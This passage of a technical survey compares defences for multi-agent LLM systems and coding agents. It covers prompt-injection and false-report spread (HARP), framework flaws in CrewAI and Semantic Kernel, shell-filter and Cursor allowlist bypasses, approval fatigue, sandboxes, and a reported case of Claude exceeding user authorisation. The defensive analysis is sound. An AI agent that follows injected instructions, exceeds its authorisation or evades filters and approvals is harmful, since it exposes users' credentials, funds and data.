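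Hostile data can still determine which planned branch a team takes, and it can supply false values. A team that pays invoices needs a route from the agent that reads mail to the agent that makes payments, and a false account number can pass along that route. Stopping this requires checking the payment's arguments, for example against a supplier register.

A graph of hand-offs has to limit the orchestrator's choices as well as the channels between agents. *The Show-Up Attack* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger attacker, who controls one of the agents and wants it to take part in tasks outside its role. This could happen on a phone where an assistant coordinates agents from many companies. As a defence, the researchers made every assignment go through the supervisor, but they didn't restrict which agents the supervisor could consult. The malicious agent could no longer take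 over coordination. However, when it persuaded honest agents to recommend it, the supervisor still involved it in more than 85% of the tasks with both models tested.

Signed tokens could let agents check the requests they receive. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a team of four agents in which each token is valid for only one task. With such tokens, an agent that runs code could refuse work that arrives without a token for the user's task.

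### HARP: measuring how far a false report spreads

An attack success rate does not show how many agents an attack misled along the way. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, measure this by running each request twice from the same starting data, once cleanly and once with a deliberate change to an agent or to the information that agents share. They score how far each agent's output differs from its output in the clean run, using fixed rules and two AI judges, and then calculate:

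```
local harm    = sum of the scores of the attacked agents
global harm   = sum of the scores of all agents in the run
amplification = global harm / local harm
```

The test team had seven specialist agents for financial work, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Each of the twelve scenarios had 100 requests, half of which triggered the attack. The table gives averages without a defence, then the results with IntegrityGuard, the researchers' own defence.

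| What the attack changed | Attack success | Local harm | Global harm | Amplification | Attack success with IntegrityGuard | Ordinary requests handled with IntegrityGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 58% | 0.22 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 25% | 67% |
| Several agents together | 69% | 0.74 | 1.09 | 1.5 | 12% | 60% |
| Shared information | 71% | 0.76 | 1.20 | 1.6 | 5% | 67% |
| Agents or memory, after a delay | 60% | 0.78 | 1.12 | 1.5 | 8% | 88% |

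In the worst single-agent case, attacks that lowered the risk specialist's ratings succeeded 88% of the time, with an amplification of 4.6, because later agents treated the ratings as evidence. The team already had fixed hand-offs for sensitive work, and every transfer had to pass policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks before a final decision. However, the fixed order did not ensure that the information in those checks was true.

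IntegrityGuard uses a model to compare each agent's final output with its assigned task and tool results, and blocks the output if it conflicts with them. It reduced attack success considerably, but the team handled only 60% to 88% of ordinary requests with it, compared with at least 97% without it.

Amplification is the ratio of global harm to local harm. Global harm includes local harm, so the ratio can't fall below 1, and it tends to fall as the attacker changes more agents. Low ratios for group attacks therefore don't mean those attacks are milder. The ratio can also fall without any reduction in global harm. In the attack that inflated a stock price, IntegrityGuard lowered amplification from 3.4 to 1.5, but global harm stayed at 0.55. Local harm rose from 0.16 to 0.36, probably because a blocked output also differs from the clean run and so counts as harm. The guard did help, but the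 better evidence is the fall in attack success from 44% to 6%.

Language models' outputs also vary between runs without an attack. HARP's formula does not subtract this variation, which could inflate the ratio when the attacked agent's own change is small. Comparing pairs of clean runs would show by how much. The researchers inserted the changes directly, so the results don't show how easily an outsider could cause them. The tests also didn't include attackers who adapt to a defence.

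### What a team loses with fixed hand-offs

If a task follows a fixed route that includes no agent that runs code, a false error cannot redirect the team to one. But companies use teams partly because the orchestrator can change course. A file may really be locked or need a different program, and a harness that blocks every unplanned step will also block the steps needed to recover. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that a workflow graph can express only the task structures its designer foresaw. Such a graph works poorly when the number of subtasks, or the right agent for a step, depends on an earlier result.

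Many companies seem willing to accept this. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), many production systems have moved from open-ended conversations between agents to explicit graphs. The loss is small for paying invoices, because the steps are the same every week. It is much larger for debugging software, because the team has to read strangers' files and run code, often in an unpredictable order. A graph for that work has to permit the hand-off that the attack uses. Isolating the agent that runs code then matters more, although Triedman and colleagues note that an attacker can still reach any data the team keeps in the isolated environment.

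A reasonable compromise is to let the orchestrator choose freely among read-only agents, but require a fixed route or a person's approval before any agent runs code, sends data out or spends money. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes graphs like this, with a gate before irreversible actions. The read-only agents can still return false reports, but unless an action based on one passes the gate, the harm is mostly limited to a wrong answer.

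Restricting the orchestrator too tightly can keep it from detecting forged data. In Wang and Mannby's test of Claude Code, the orchestrator could only delegate, so it could not open the forged file and notice the problem. When they told the orchestrator to read the record itself, the error rate on a sample of 40 questions fell from 15 to zero. Telling it that the files might be unreliable worked almost as well, with one error. CaMeL relies on the opposite principle, that the model making the plan should never see untrusted text. The two approaches are compatible if the orchestrator may read the original to check a fact, but the harness prevents anything it reads there from adding a step to the route.

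## CrewAI and AutoGen compared: how much the framework matters

The false error messages that redirected AutoGen's agents also worked on CrewAI and MetaGPT, so a company may not gain much by choosing one framework over another. In 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same application on CrewAI and AutoGen and ran nine attacks on both versions. It concluded that most of the weaknesses came from design and configuration, not from either framework. But later experiments found large differences between frameworks, and other researchers found serious flaws in the frameworks' own code.

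### The same investment assistant, built twice

Unit 42's application helps customers manage a portfolio of shares. An orchestrator talks to the customer and passes work to a news agent and a stock agent. The news agent has a search engine and a web reader. The stock agent can query and update the portfolio database, look up prices, and run Python code to draw charts. The CrewAI and AutoGen versions used the same instructions, language models and tools.

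In eight of the attacks, the attacker was just a customer typing requests into a new session. In the attack on conversation history, the attacker controlled a web page that the assistant read for another user.

| What the attacker obtained | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| The list of agents, their instructions and their tool descriptions (three attacks) | The models could see this information, and nothing outside them kept it private |
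| Pages from a private server | The web reader accepted any address, including internal ones |
| Credential files from the host machine | The code tool's container shared a folder that held sensitive files |
| An access token for the company's cloud account | Code in the container could reach the cloud provider's metadata service |
| Every customer's transactions | A database tool was open to SQL injection |
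| One other customer's transaction | A lookup tool did not check who owned the record |
| A user's conversation history | The web reader would contact any site and send data as part of the address |

Knowing the agents' instructions and tool descriptions does little harm by itself, but it helps an attacker plan. The attack on conversation history assumes the attacker already knows the web reader's name and input format.

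Getting the web reader to open an internal page is a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker cannot reach. The metadata service is an attractive target because it is an internal address where a cloud server can look up facts about itself, including a token that lets its programs use other cloud services. Anyone who holds the token may be able to act as the agent.

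In the attack on a single transaction, the customer asked for a transaction by its number, and the tool returned it even though it belonged to someone else. A filter that looks for hostile prompts had nothing to detect, because the request contained nothing malicious. The tool itself should have checked that the record belonged to the logged-in customer. Unit 42 recommends content filtering, which Palo Alto Networks sells, against all the attacks except this one.

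The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than Unit 42 drew from it. Unit 42 published no success rates, so the attacks may have worked far more often on one framework than on the other. Both versions also used the same tools, including a search engine and web reader from CrewAI's own collection, so any weakness in those tools would appear in both. The test could show that changing the orchestration code did not remove the weaknesses, but not whether one framework supplies safer tools or default settings.

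### CrewAI's code tool and its silent fallback

Less than a year later, four flaws in CrewAI itself became public. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes them in *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), an advisory first published on March 30. Yarden Porat, who also found the LangGraph checkpoint flaws, reported the CrewAI flaws.

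Two of the flaws are in tools that read data. CrewAI's JSON loader opened any file path it received (CVE-2026-2285), so an attacker who could influence the agent could read files elsewhere on the server. Its search tools, which find passages to add to the model's context, did not properly check web addresses (CVE-2026-2286). Unit 42's web reader lacked a similar check.

The other two are in the Code Interpreter, a tool that runs Python scripts written by the agent. CrewAI normally ran these scripts in Docker, software that isolates a program in a container. CrewAI's *Code Interpreter* explains what happened when Docker was missing or unreachable. In outline:

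```
run_code(script):
    if Docker is available:
        run script in a container
    else:
        run script in restricted Python on the host
```

The restricted version of Python blocked a list of dangerous modules, but the list omitted one that lets a script call C functions (CVE-2026-2275). The restrictions do not apply to those functions, so a hostile script could use them to escape and run with the CrewAI program's permissions.

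CVE-2026-2287 covers the switch from Docker to restricted Python. CERT/CC writes that CrewAI did not properly check whether Docker was still running. CrewAI replied that the tool checks at the start of each execution. If that is right, the flaw was that the tool did not refuse to run the code when the check failed.

The fallback changed the agent's action space, but a list of its tools would not reveal this because the Code Interpreter kept the same name, description and arguments. With Docker, a hostile script could reach the container, its network connection and the working folder that CrewAI shared with it. Without Docker, a script that escaped could reach everything the CrewAI program could, which for the invoice assistant might include the bank credentials.

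Legitimate scripts, by contrast, could do less after the switch, because restricted Python blocks many modules and cannot install libraries. A developer might notice that some charts had stopped working, but would have little reason to suspect that attackers had gained anything. CrewAI pointed out that its documentation described the fallback, and the tool also logged which environment it was using. But few people read a server's logs while everything seems to work, and CrewAI acknowledged that the "silent fallback" could surprise users.

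A list of permitted tools and arguments reliably limits an agent only if the same call always has access to the same resources. The harness can ensure this by failing closed, which here means refusing to run the script when the container is unavailable. The drawback is that the assistant can't run any code until someone restarts Docker.

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-2287* (2026) gives the fallback flaw a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.8. That is too high for many deployments, because an attack requires that the developer has enabled code execution, the attacker can influence the agent, and Docker is unavailable. On a server where Docker was never installed, though, the weaker mode is always in use.

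CrewAI first planned to extend the list of blocked modules and to consider an option to fail closed. By May 20, 2026, it had removed the Code Interpreter altogether, and it now directs developers to separate sandbox services. It also added shared checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools, and stated that current releases fix all four flaws. (The body of CERT/CC's advisory still contains the older sentence that no complete patch is available.)

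The check on web addresses needed more work. A public page can redirect a program to an internal address after the original address has passed the check, and a domain name can lead to a different machine by the time the program connects. CrewAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix on June 26 for a redirect bypass in the tools that read web pages. A release on August 19 applied the check to every redirect and to the network address of the machine the program connects to. Developers can still turn the protection off with a setting, so an up-to-date version doesn't prove that the check is active.

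### Experiments that keep the model fixed

Unit 42 asked whether an attack could work on both CrewAI and AutoGen. To compare how often attacks work on each framework, researchers have to run many of them on the same model and change only the software around it.

*Agent-Fence*, a 2026 symposium paper by Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, tested eight agent designs on the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The agents answered 91 research questions that each required facts from several articles. During the conversations, the researchers gradually introduced attacks from 14 classes, such as poisoned documents, attempts to run up the agent's costs, and messages that confused it about who could authorize an action.

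The researchers counted a security break if a run contained at least one of these:

- a tool call that the agent was not allowed to make, or one that exceeded its budget
- a permitted tool with unsafe arguments
- an action taken on the authority of someone who lacked it
- corrupted state or a replaced goal
- a wrong answer that the attack had caused

The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent unrelated to AutoGen. CrewAI had the second-highest rate, at 48%. The test did not include AutoGen.

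These figures come from each design's standard settings. The researchers also loosened one setting at a time, for example by allowing more retries or a wider choice of tools. Breaks from code-execution attacks then rose from 22% to 49%, and those from attacks on delegation between agents rose from 18% to 46%. The 27-point rise for code execution is larger than the 22-point gap between LangGraph and AutoGPT. Breaks from poisoned documents and manipulated plans depended much less on these settings, but switching off persistent memory in two of the agents reduced both by up to 35%.

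Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. Puppala and colleagues mark all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, a label that requires a break rate of at least 30% under standard settings, but they report an average below 20% for that attack under the same settings. They do not state which version of each framework they tested, and they write that they do not claim to rank implementations. They wanted to find design patterns that raise or lower the risk, and their results on memory and settings are more useful for that than how the eight designs rank.

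Julie Brunias presented another comparison at the DEF CON security conference on August 8, 2026. *SADF* (2026), the project's public repository, describes 32 attacks on agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each attack was run 20 times on each framework, for a total of 640 runs per framework. The tools were simulated, so a hijacked email tool, for instance, sent nothing. The table compares the main results with those of Puppala and colleagues.

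| Framework | Puppala and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B | *SADF*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 48% | 11.9% |
| LangGraph | 29% | not tested |
| LangChain | not tested | 18.1% |
| AutoGen | not tested | 20.0% |
| AutoGPT | 51% | not tested |
| SmolAgents | not tested | 31.1% |
| No framework | not tested | 15.6% |

The absolute rates are not comparable because the two projects used different attacks and counted different events as failures. The rankings are more surprising, since CrewAI did worse than all but one of the designs in *Agent-Fence* but better than every other framework in *SADF*. LangChain's agents run on LangGraph, so the two sets of results roughly conflict on which of these families is safer.

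The highest rate in *SADF* is 2.6 times the lowest. In *SADF*, a news article about the project, Callahan (2026) quotes an explanation that SmolAgents, an open-source toolkit, did poorly because its detailed record of each reasoning step puts intermediate tool outputs back into the context, where they can influence the model again. Attacks involving leaks through logs, errors and comments succeeded in 64% of runs on SmolAgents and 15% on CrewAI.

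The 640 runs per framework consist of 32 attacks repeated 20 times each. Repeats of one attack on the same model are likely to end similarly, so they provide less information than 640 independent runs would. If each attack either always worked or always failed, it would account for about 3 percentage points. The 8-point gap between CrewAI and AutoGen would then come from fewer than three attacks, and the 19-point gap between CrewAI and SmolAgents from about six. The second gap is therefore more convincing, though neither is precise. The 15.6% figure for no framework originally came from only 32 runs, but Callahan reports almost the same rate, 15.5%, from an enlarged dataset.

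Testing only a few attacks can also produce a misleading success rate of zero. No memory-poisoning attempt succeeded in 240 runs across the four frameworks, but those runs repeated just three attacks. MemGhost's emails succeeded in most background runs against an agent using the same Claude model.

Scoring can distort the results even more than the choice of attacks. *SADF* first used a simple text search, which gave attack success rates of 90% to 100% for Claude models because it counted refusals that quoted the attack as successes. Excluding refusals reduced Sonnet's rate to 16%. The repository also keeps figures from an earlier version of the project in folders labelled as fabricated and superseded. The current results come with logs that others can inspect, but another team should repeat the test before anyone chooses a framework based on it.

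### Why the order can change with the model

An experiment by Lasso Security may help explain why CrewAI's position changed so much. TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* describes how the company had five models act as attackers, running each on two harnesses, LangChain's deepagents and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The attackers tried to extract secrets or harmful content from five simulated applications. Each model made 100 attempts on each harness, for a total of 1,000 runs.

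Averaged over all five models, the harnesses performed almost equally. But Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times on deepagents and only once on the Claude SDK. The SDK uses Anthropic's message format, and translating it for Kimi cut the average attack from 14.3 turns to one. A safety filter also blocked about 20 attempts by GPT-5.4 on deepagents and none on the SDK for the same tasks, apparently because the two harnesses format requests differently.

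This experiment varied the attacker's harness, so it doesn't measure how well either harness protects an agent. It does show that the choice of harness can have almost no effect on average and still matter greatly for a particular model. The attacks with false error messages showed a similar pattern. With GPT-4o, AutoGen's Magentic-One ran the hostile program slightly less often than CrewAI did, but with GPT-4o-mini it did so about twice as often.

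A break rate therefore describes a model and a harness together. Puppala and colleagues repeated part of their test on a second model and found the same relative differences. This is some evidence that designs have effects of their own, but not enough to predict how CrewAI would compare with LangGraph on an untested model. A company that has already chosen its model would learn more by running the same attacks on its two or three candidate frameworks, with the settings and tools it plans to use.

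### Check Point's case for treating the framework as a boundary

Such break rates mostly measure how an agent behaves when its code works as intended. Check Point's Porat and Tal looked for flaws in the code itself. The eleven they presented at Black Hat affected LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's ADK, and included the checkpoint flaws in LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework.

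Most of the flaws were types programmers have known for decades. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, lists unsafe deserialization, SSRF, path traversal and use-after-free, an error in which a program uses memory it has already released. The vendors paid $17,133.70 in bounties for them, most of it from Microsoft.

One of the CrewAI flaws was in how it read PDF files. Tal explained on Claroty's podcast that CrewAI called a function to extract a document's text, and its developers probably didn't realise that the function also processed images, fonts and compressed data. The function used a vulnerable parser with a history going back to about 2005. If the invoice assistant had used this parser, opening a hostile invoice could have been enough to attack the harness, even if the model followed no instructions in it.

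The ADK flaw involved a built-in assistant for developers. The assistant could run code, was available through a web interface that required no login by default, and did not appear in the list of applications. ADK's standard command for deploying an agent to Google's cloud also published this assistant. An attacker who found it could obtain API keys and the cloud account's credentials. According to Callahan, Google at first refused to classify this as a bug, then issued a partial fix and paid $3,133.70. It assigned no CVE number.

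From these cases, Porat and Tal argue that a framework must be a security boundary of its own. Developers should assume that some injections will succeed, and the framework should treat everything the model reads or outputs as if it came from an attacker. A flaw in shared code can affect many agents at once, and an attacker may be able to reach it just by talking to one agent. Check Point adds that an old flaw like SQL injection becomes much more dangerous in software with access to customer data, passwords and internal networks.

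Tal's argument is persuasive, but he overstates it by describing framework flaws as having no preconditions. The LangGraph chain worked only with certain databases and a search filter that was open to users, and CrewAI's code flaws mattered only if a developer had enabled the tool. Tal also expects the model to be at fault in very few of this year's agent failures. That seems doubtful because MemGhost's emails worked without a defect in the code that loads or stores memory.

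The number of known flaws is a poor way to compare frameworks because it depends on where researchers have looked and what vendors choose to announce. Tal reports 21 findings and 12 CVE numbers for the wider project, which included Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' code on the same machines. The researchers could read other customers' secrets there, and Cloudflare rated two of the findings critical but issued neither CVE numbers nor an advisory. People also download the underlying software and run it themselves, and anyone still using a version from before the June 2026 fixes would find no warning in a vulnerability database.

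### Where the findings conflict

For most of the attacks Unit 42 describes, its conclusion is compatible with Check Point's. No framework can supply the rule that customers may see only their own transactions, so the application's developer is responsible for the ownership check whichever framework they use. Even a developer who writes that check correctly is still exposed to a flaw in the framework's PDF parser.

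The two positions conflict over one statement Unit 42 made in 2025, that the CrewAI and AutoGen frameworks "are NOT vulnerable". Unit 42 may have meant only that its nine attacks did not depend on defects in the frameworks, but the CERT/CC advisory later contradicted the statement as a general claim about CrewAI.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether bundled tools and default settings count as part of the framework. Unit 42 treated a web reader that accepts internal addresses as an unsafe tool chosen by the developer. CrewAI later treated similar behaviour in its tools as its own flaw. CrewAI's view is more useful because one shared check protected more than 20 tools, while advice protects only the applications of developers who follow it.

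The evidence is also getting old. Unit 42's experiment dates from spring 2025, and CrewAI published 21 numbered releases between June 26 and September 9, 2026 alone. AutoGen is now in maintenance mode, and neither *Agent-Fence* nor *SADF* tested Microsoft Agent Framework, the successor that Microsoft recommends.

Restricting an agent's tools improves security more dependably than changing frameworks. In Unit 42's application, removing the code interpreter would have prevented the theft of the credential files and the cloud token. Limiting the web reader to approved news sites would have protected the private server and stopped the assistant from sending conversations to an attacker's site. Together, these changes would have blocked four of the nine attacks on either framework, though the assistant would have lost custom charts and some news coverage. Unit 42's results give no evidence that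 switching between AutoGen and CrewAI would have blocked any of the attacks.

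## Semantic Kernel and coding agents: permitted tools with unrestricted arguments

Removing tools from an agent makes it safer only if the remaining tools can't do the same things. An agent whose only tool is a shell can have a larger action space than an agent with fifty tools, because shell commands can start almost any program on the machine and control what it does.

Each tool adds as many actions to the action space as it has possible arguments. If the invoice assistant's pay tool accepts only the number of one of this week's 40 invoices, it adds 40 actions. A 20-character shell command made from the 95 printable ASCII characters has 95²⁰ possible values, or about 4 × 10³⁹. Most of these are gibberish, and the danger depends on how the program uses the argument, not on the number of possible values. A search box accepts just as many texts, but it is harmless if the program only compares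 the text with stored records. An argument is risky when a program treats it as code, a file path or an address to contact, and developers don't always notice when a tool does this.

### A search term that Python ran as code

*When prompts become shells* (Microsoft, 2026) describes two flaws in Semantic Kernel, the company's agent toolkit. To demonstrate the first, the researchers built a hotel finder with a search tool that took a city name. If a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the tool with "Paris". Semantic Kernel then filtered out hotels in other cities and ranked the rest by how well they matched the request.

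To filter the hotels, Semantic Kernel wrote a one-line Python function as text, pasted the city into it and evaluated the result. In outline:

```
filter_text = "keep the record if its city is '" + city + "'"
filter      = evaluate(filter_text)      # Python runs this text as code
```

A quotation mark in the city name could end the quoted text early, as it could in the filter keys in LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer, and Python would treat the rest as code. Anyone who could influence the model's choice of city could therefore run code on the computer hosting the agent. Microsoft demonstrated this with a single prompt (CVE-2026-26030).

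Semantic Kernel checked that the text was a single function expression, searched it for a list of dangerous names, and then evaluated it without access to Python's built-in functions. But the list was incomplete, and Python code can reach powerful parts of the language from an ordinary value without calling a built-in function. CrewAI's code tool had a similar gap in its list of blocked modules.

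Version 1.39.4 of the Python package replaced most of this blocklist with allowlists. A filter may now contain only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons and arithmetic, and call only certain functions. It may name only one variable, the record being checked. Semantic Kernel therefore rejects constructs that the developers didn't anticipate by default. Comparing the stored city directly with the requested one would be simpler, because there would be no text to evaluate, but it would support fewer kinds of filter.

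The flaw has the maximum CVSS score of 10 in its CVE record, MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (2026). The score overstates the risk for most users, since an agent was vulnerable only if it searched the toolkit's in-memory store with the default filter. For people who can't upgrade, the workaround in the record is to avoid that store in production. A US government assessment added the day after publication lists no known exploitation.

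### A file path that led out of the sandbox

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in a plugin that runs Python code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. Code in the sandbox cannot reach the host, the computer that runs the agent, so the plugin has helper functions on the host that copy files into and out of the sandbox. In the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, someone had accidentally marked the download function as a tool the model could call.

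The model could then set the path where a file was saved on the host, and the function accepted any path. An attacker who injected instructions could make the agent create a program in the sandbox and save it in a folder from which the host would later run it. Neither tool looks especially dangerous by itself, since one runs code in isolation and the other copies a file.

Microsoft removed the mark in version 1.71.0, so the agent can no longer call the download function. Developers can still call it from their own code, but it now converts the path to its full form and checks the result against a list of permitted folders. The conversion has to come first because a path can begin in a permitted folder and then lead back out of it.

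In both the Python and .NET versions, the upload function accepted any path on the host, so an injected prompt could make the agent copy credential files into the sandbox. Microsoft added path checks to this function too, but developers have to switch them on.

For users who could not upgrade, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) recommends adding a filter that checks the path in every upload or download call before it runs. Progent extends this idea into a policy language for tool arguments in general.

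### Filters that read one command while the shell runs another

A coding agent usually needs a shell to build software, run tests and search files. Many harnesses therefore check each command against a list, either of dangerous patterns to block or of familiar commands to run without asking.

A list of approved program names does not restrict the arguments passed to those programs. Ordinary utilities often have options that write files or start other programs, and an attacker who influences the arguments can use those options. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) reports that this weakness allowed remote code execution in three popular agents, which the security company could not name because disclosure was still under way.

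Checking the entire command does not solve the problem, because the shell rewrites a command before running it. It removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values, and runs any commands nested inside the main one to insert their output. The filter and the shell therefore work on different strings:

```
the filter checks:  text
the shell runs:     expand(text)
```

Many different strings expand to the same command, so a list of forbidden patterns can't cover them all, and adding more patterns helps very little. Programmers have known this for decades, but Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a survey published on June 30, 2026, found such filters in several of the most popular open-source agents.

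| Protection | Agents | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns compared with the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Hermes failed on all five types of disguised command; opencode missed 16 of 16 test commands and Goose 22 of 23 |
| Command split into words, then compared as text | Roo Code, Cline with its optional filter | Missed 4 of 18 and 2 of 13 |
| No filter; a person approves commands | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No protection once automatic approval is on |
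| A disposable container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Host protected, unless the user chooses to run commands locally |
| Parsing, with a question to the user in doubtful cases | Continue | None of 21 test commands ran without permission |

Adversa AI counts ten of the 11 agents as exploitable, but only five of the ten had a filter that failed, and two protect the host by default. For the attacks to work, the harness had to run commands on the host without human approval, as many automated build systems do, and the model had to output the harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in all the live tests, refused direct requests but often output the same commands when they appeared to be routine steps in a project's own files. Adversa AI did not test proprietary agents such as Claude Code and Cursor.

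Continue, the only agent that resisted, splits a command into words as the shell would and also applies its rules to nested commands. It asks the user when a command contains a variable or sends its output to a program that runs code, rather than trying to predict every result. It also blocks a list of destructive commands, even if the user has permitted them.

In a live test of 24 commands, Continue's default mode in a code editor blocked or asked about all of them. Its command-line version has an automatic mode that skips the questions. In that mode, 18 of the commands ran or would have run, and the other six were on the list of blocked commands. Most of Continue's protection therefore comes from detecting risky commands and asking the user about them, which is of little use when no user is present. Even the default mode can miss ordinary utilities that become destructive with certain options.

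### Cursor: approved commands in a changed environment

A harness can interpret a command correctly and still be wrong about its effect, because a program's behaviour also depends on environment variables, which are named settings it reads when it starts. Some make the program load extra code or use another program for part of its work.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, lets users list commands that the agent may run without asking. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Agent Security Paradox*, found that Cursor also ran some commands that were not on the list, even when the list was empty. Cursor's check missed these commands because they are built into the shell, and it looked for commands that start a separate program. Through an injected prompt, an attacker could use them to change an environment variable without the user noticing. A routine command that the user had approved would then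 also run the attacker's code, even though the command's text had not changed (CVE-2026-22708).

Automatic approval made this attack easier. A user who approved commands one at a time would be asked before the routine command ran, although it would look harmless. If the command was on the list, the user wasn't asked, so each everyday command approved in advance gave the attacker another possible trigger. Some of Lisichkin's attacks didn't need a trigger, because the built-in commands could write files or run code themselves.

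Lisichkin's company, Pillar Security, reported the flaw on August 11, 2025. Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September and in January 2026 released a fix that requires the user's approval for any command Cursor's server cannot classify. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* lists version 2.3 as the fixed version and gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.2. The score is based on there being no public exploit code, but Lisichkin's post, dated the same day as the record, contained some.

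This was at least the third flaw in Cursor's allowlist within six months. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025) records one that Cursor fixed in version 1.3. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another, which affected versions from 1.3.4 until 2.0. Cursor warned users that the allowlist is "not a security guarantee".

### What each remedy costs

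The most reliable remedy is to replace the shell with narrow tools. Each tool starts one particular program and passes it a list of separate arguments, so no shell interprets the text:

```
search_files(pattern, folder):
    refuse unless folder is inside the project
    start the search program with:
        [fixed options, end-of-options marker, pattern, folder]
```

The marker stops the program from treating the model's text as another option. Trail of Bits recommends argument separation and sandboxing to limit the damage from injected arguments.

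Typed arguments add development time and reduce flexibility, because someone has to write a tool for each kind of work. As with fixed hand-offs in a team, these drawbacks are small for the invoice assistant and much larger for a coding agent. Typed arguments also protect a coding agent less well. Even a tool that takes no arguments and only runs a project's tests will run whatever code is in those tests, which a stranger or the agent itself may have written.

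Parsing commands lets the agent keep shell access. Adversa AI estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce Continue's design in two days. The bigger drawback is the extra confirmation prompts, because Continue cannot distinguish harmless variables from dangerous ones and prompts for both. Developers confirm several harmless commands per session, which tempts them to turn on automatic mode. A parser that examines one command at a time also misses changes that earlier commands made to the environment.

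Approval by a person needs no new security technology, but people stop reading the prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Most of the commands were presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often. The prompt can also come too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which code from a project ran before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the project.

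Both Anthropic and Cursor now offer a model that reviews commands in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode also suspends rules that approve a whole shell or script interpreter, but keeps narrower ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Cursor's equivalent, Auto-review, became its recommended default on May 29, 2026, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. A week earlier, Cursor had deprecated the mode that asked about every action.

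An operating-system sandbox limits the files and network connections a command can reach while it runs, and applies the same limits to every program the command starts. Because the sandbox doesn't need to interpret the command, disguising it or changing an environment variable doesn't extend what it can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox must restrict both files and the network. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's private keys, and without file limits, it could escape the sandbox by changing files.

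Sandboxes also reduce approval fatigue, because the agent can work freely within the limits. Anthropic measured 84% fewer permission prompts internally. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different things, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better, and neither figure measures how many attacks a sandbox stops. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company chose sandboxing over a more detailed allowlist because approving even a seemingly harmless search command gave the agent too much power.

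The main drawback of a sandbox is that some legitimate commands fail. Even basic tests and builds can need unexpected permissions, according to Haugland. Cursor's agent at first kept retrying blocked commands, until the developers added the restriction responsible to the results. Cursor also had to build its sandbox differently for macOS and Linux, and on Windows it runs the Linux version inside a Linux subsystem. In February 2026, about a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox.

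Commands that need more access can run outside the sandbox if a person or a classifier approves them, so the weaknesses of approval still apply to those commands. By default, Cursor's agent can also read files outside the project without asking. A user or an administrator can change this by choosing a stricter mode, which Cursor introduced on October 1, 2026.

A sandbox's network allowlist can have the same weakness as a list of approved commands. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own servers. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key could make Claude upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was on the list, and nothing checked whose account would receive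 the files. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that forwards a request to its servers only if the request carries the session's own token.

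## Progent and CaMeL: limiting which actions an agent can take

To scope an agent's actions to its current task, code outside the model checks each tool call, and the harness executes it only if a policy permits that tool with those arguments:

```
scoped action space =
    { (tool, arguments) in the action space : the policy permits them now }
```

A sandbox or a list of approved commands usually stays the same whatever the user asks for. Progent and CaMeL, two research systems from 2025, set new limits for each request. An assistant asked to summarise emails then can't send any, though it could if the user asked it to.

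### How much the invoice assistant could lose

Suppose the company has $500,000 in its main account and $1,500,000 in a reserve account. Its register lists 200 suppliers, and 40 invoices worth $120,000 in total are due this week. The attacker is an outsider with no account in the register who, in the worst case, controls everything the model outputs. (All the figures are invented.)

With no limits, the assistant has general banking tools, including one that moves money between the company's own accounts. The attacker can empty the reserve into the main account and send all $2,000,000 to a stranger.

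The simplest limit is on which tools the agent has. The company keeps only the four that the job needs: list emails, open an email, look up a supplier and pay. The attacker can no longer reach the reserve, but can still take $500,000 because the pay tool accepts any account and any amount. Removing the pay tool would prevent the theft, but the agent could no longer do its job.

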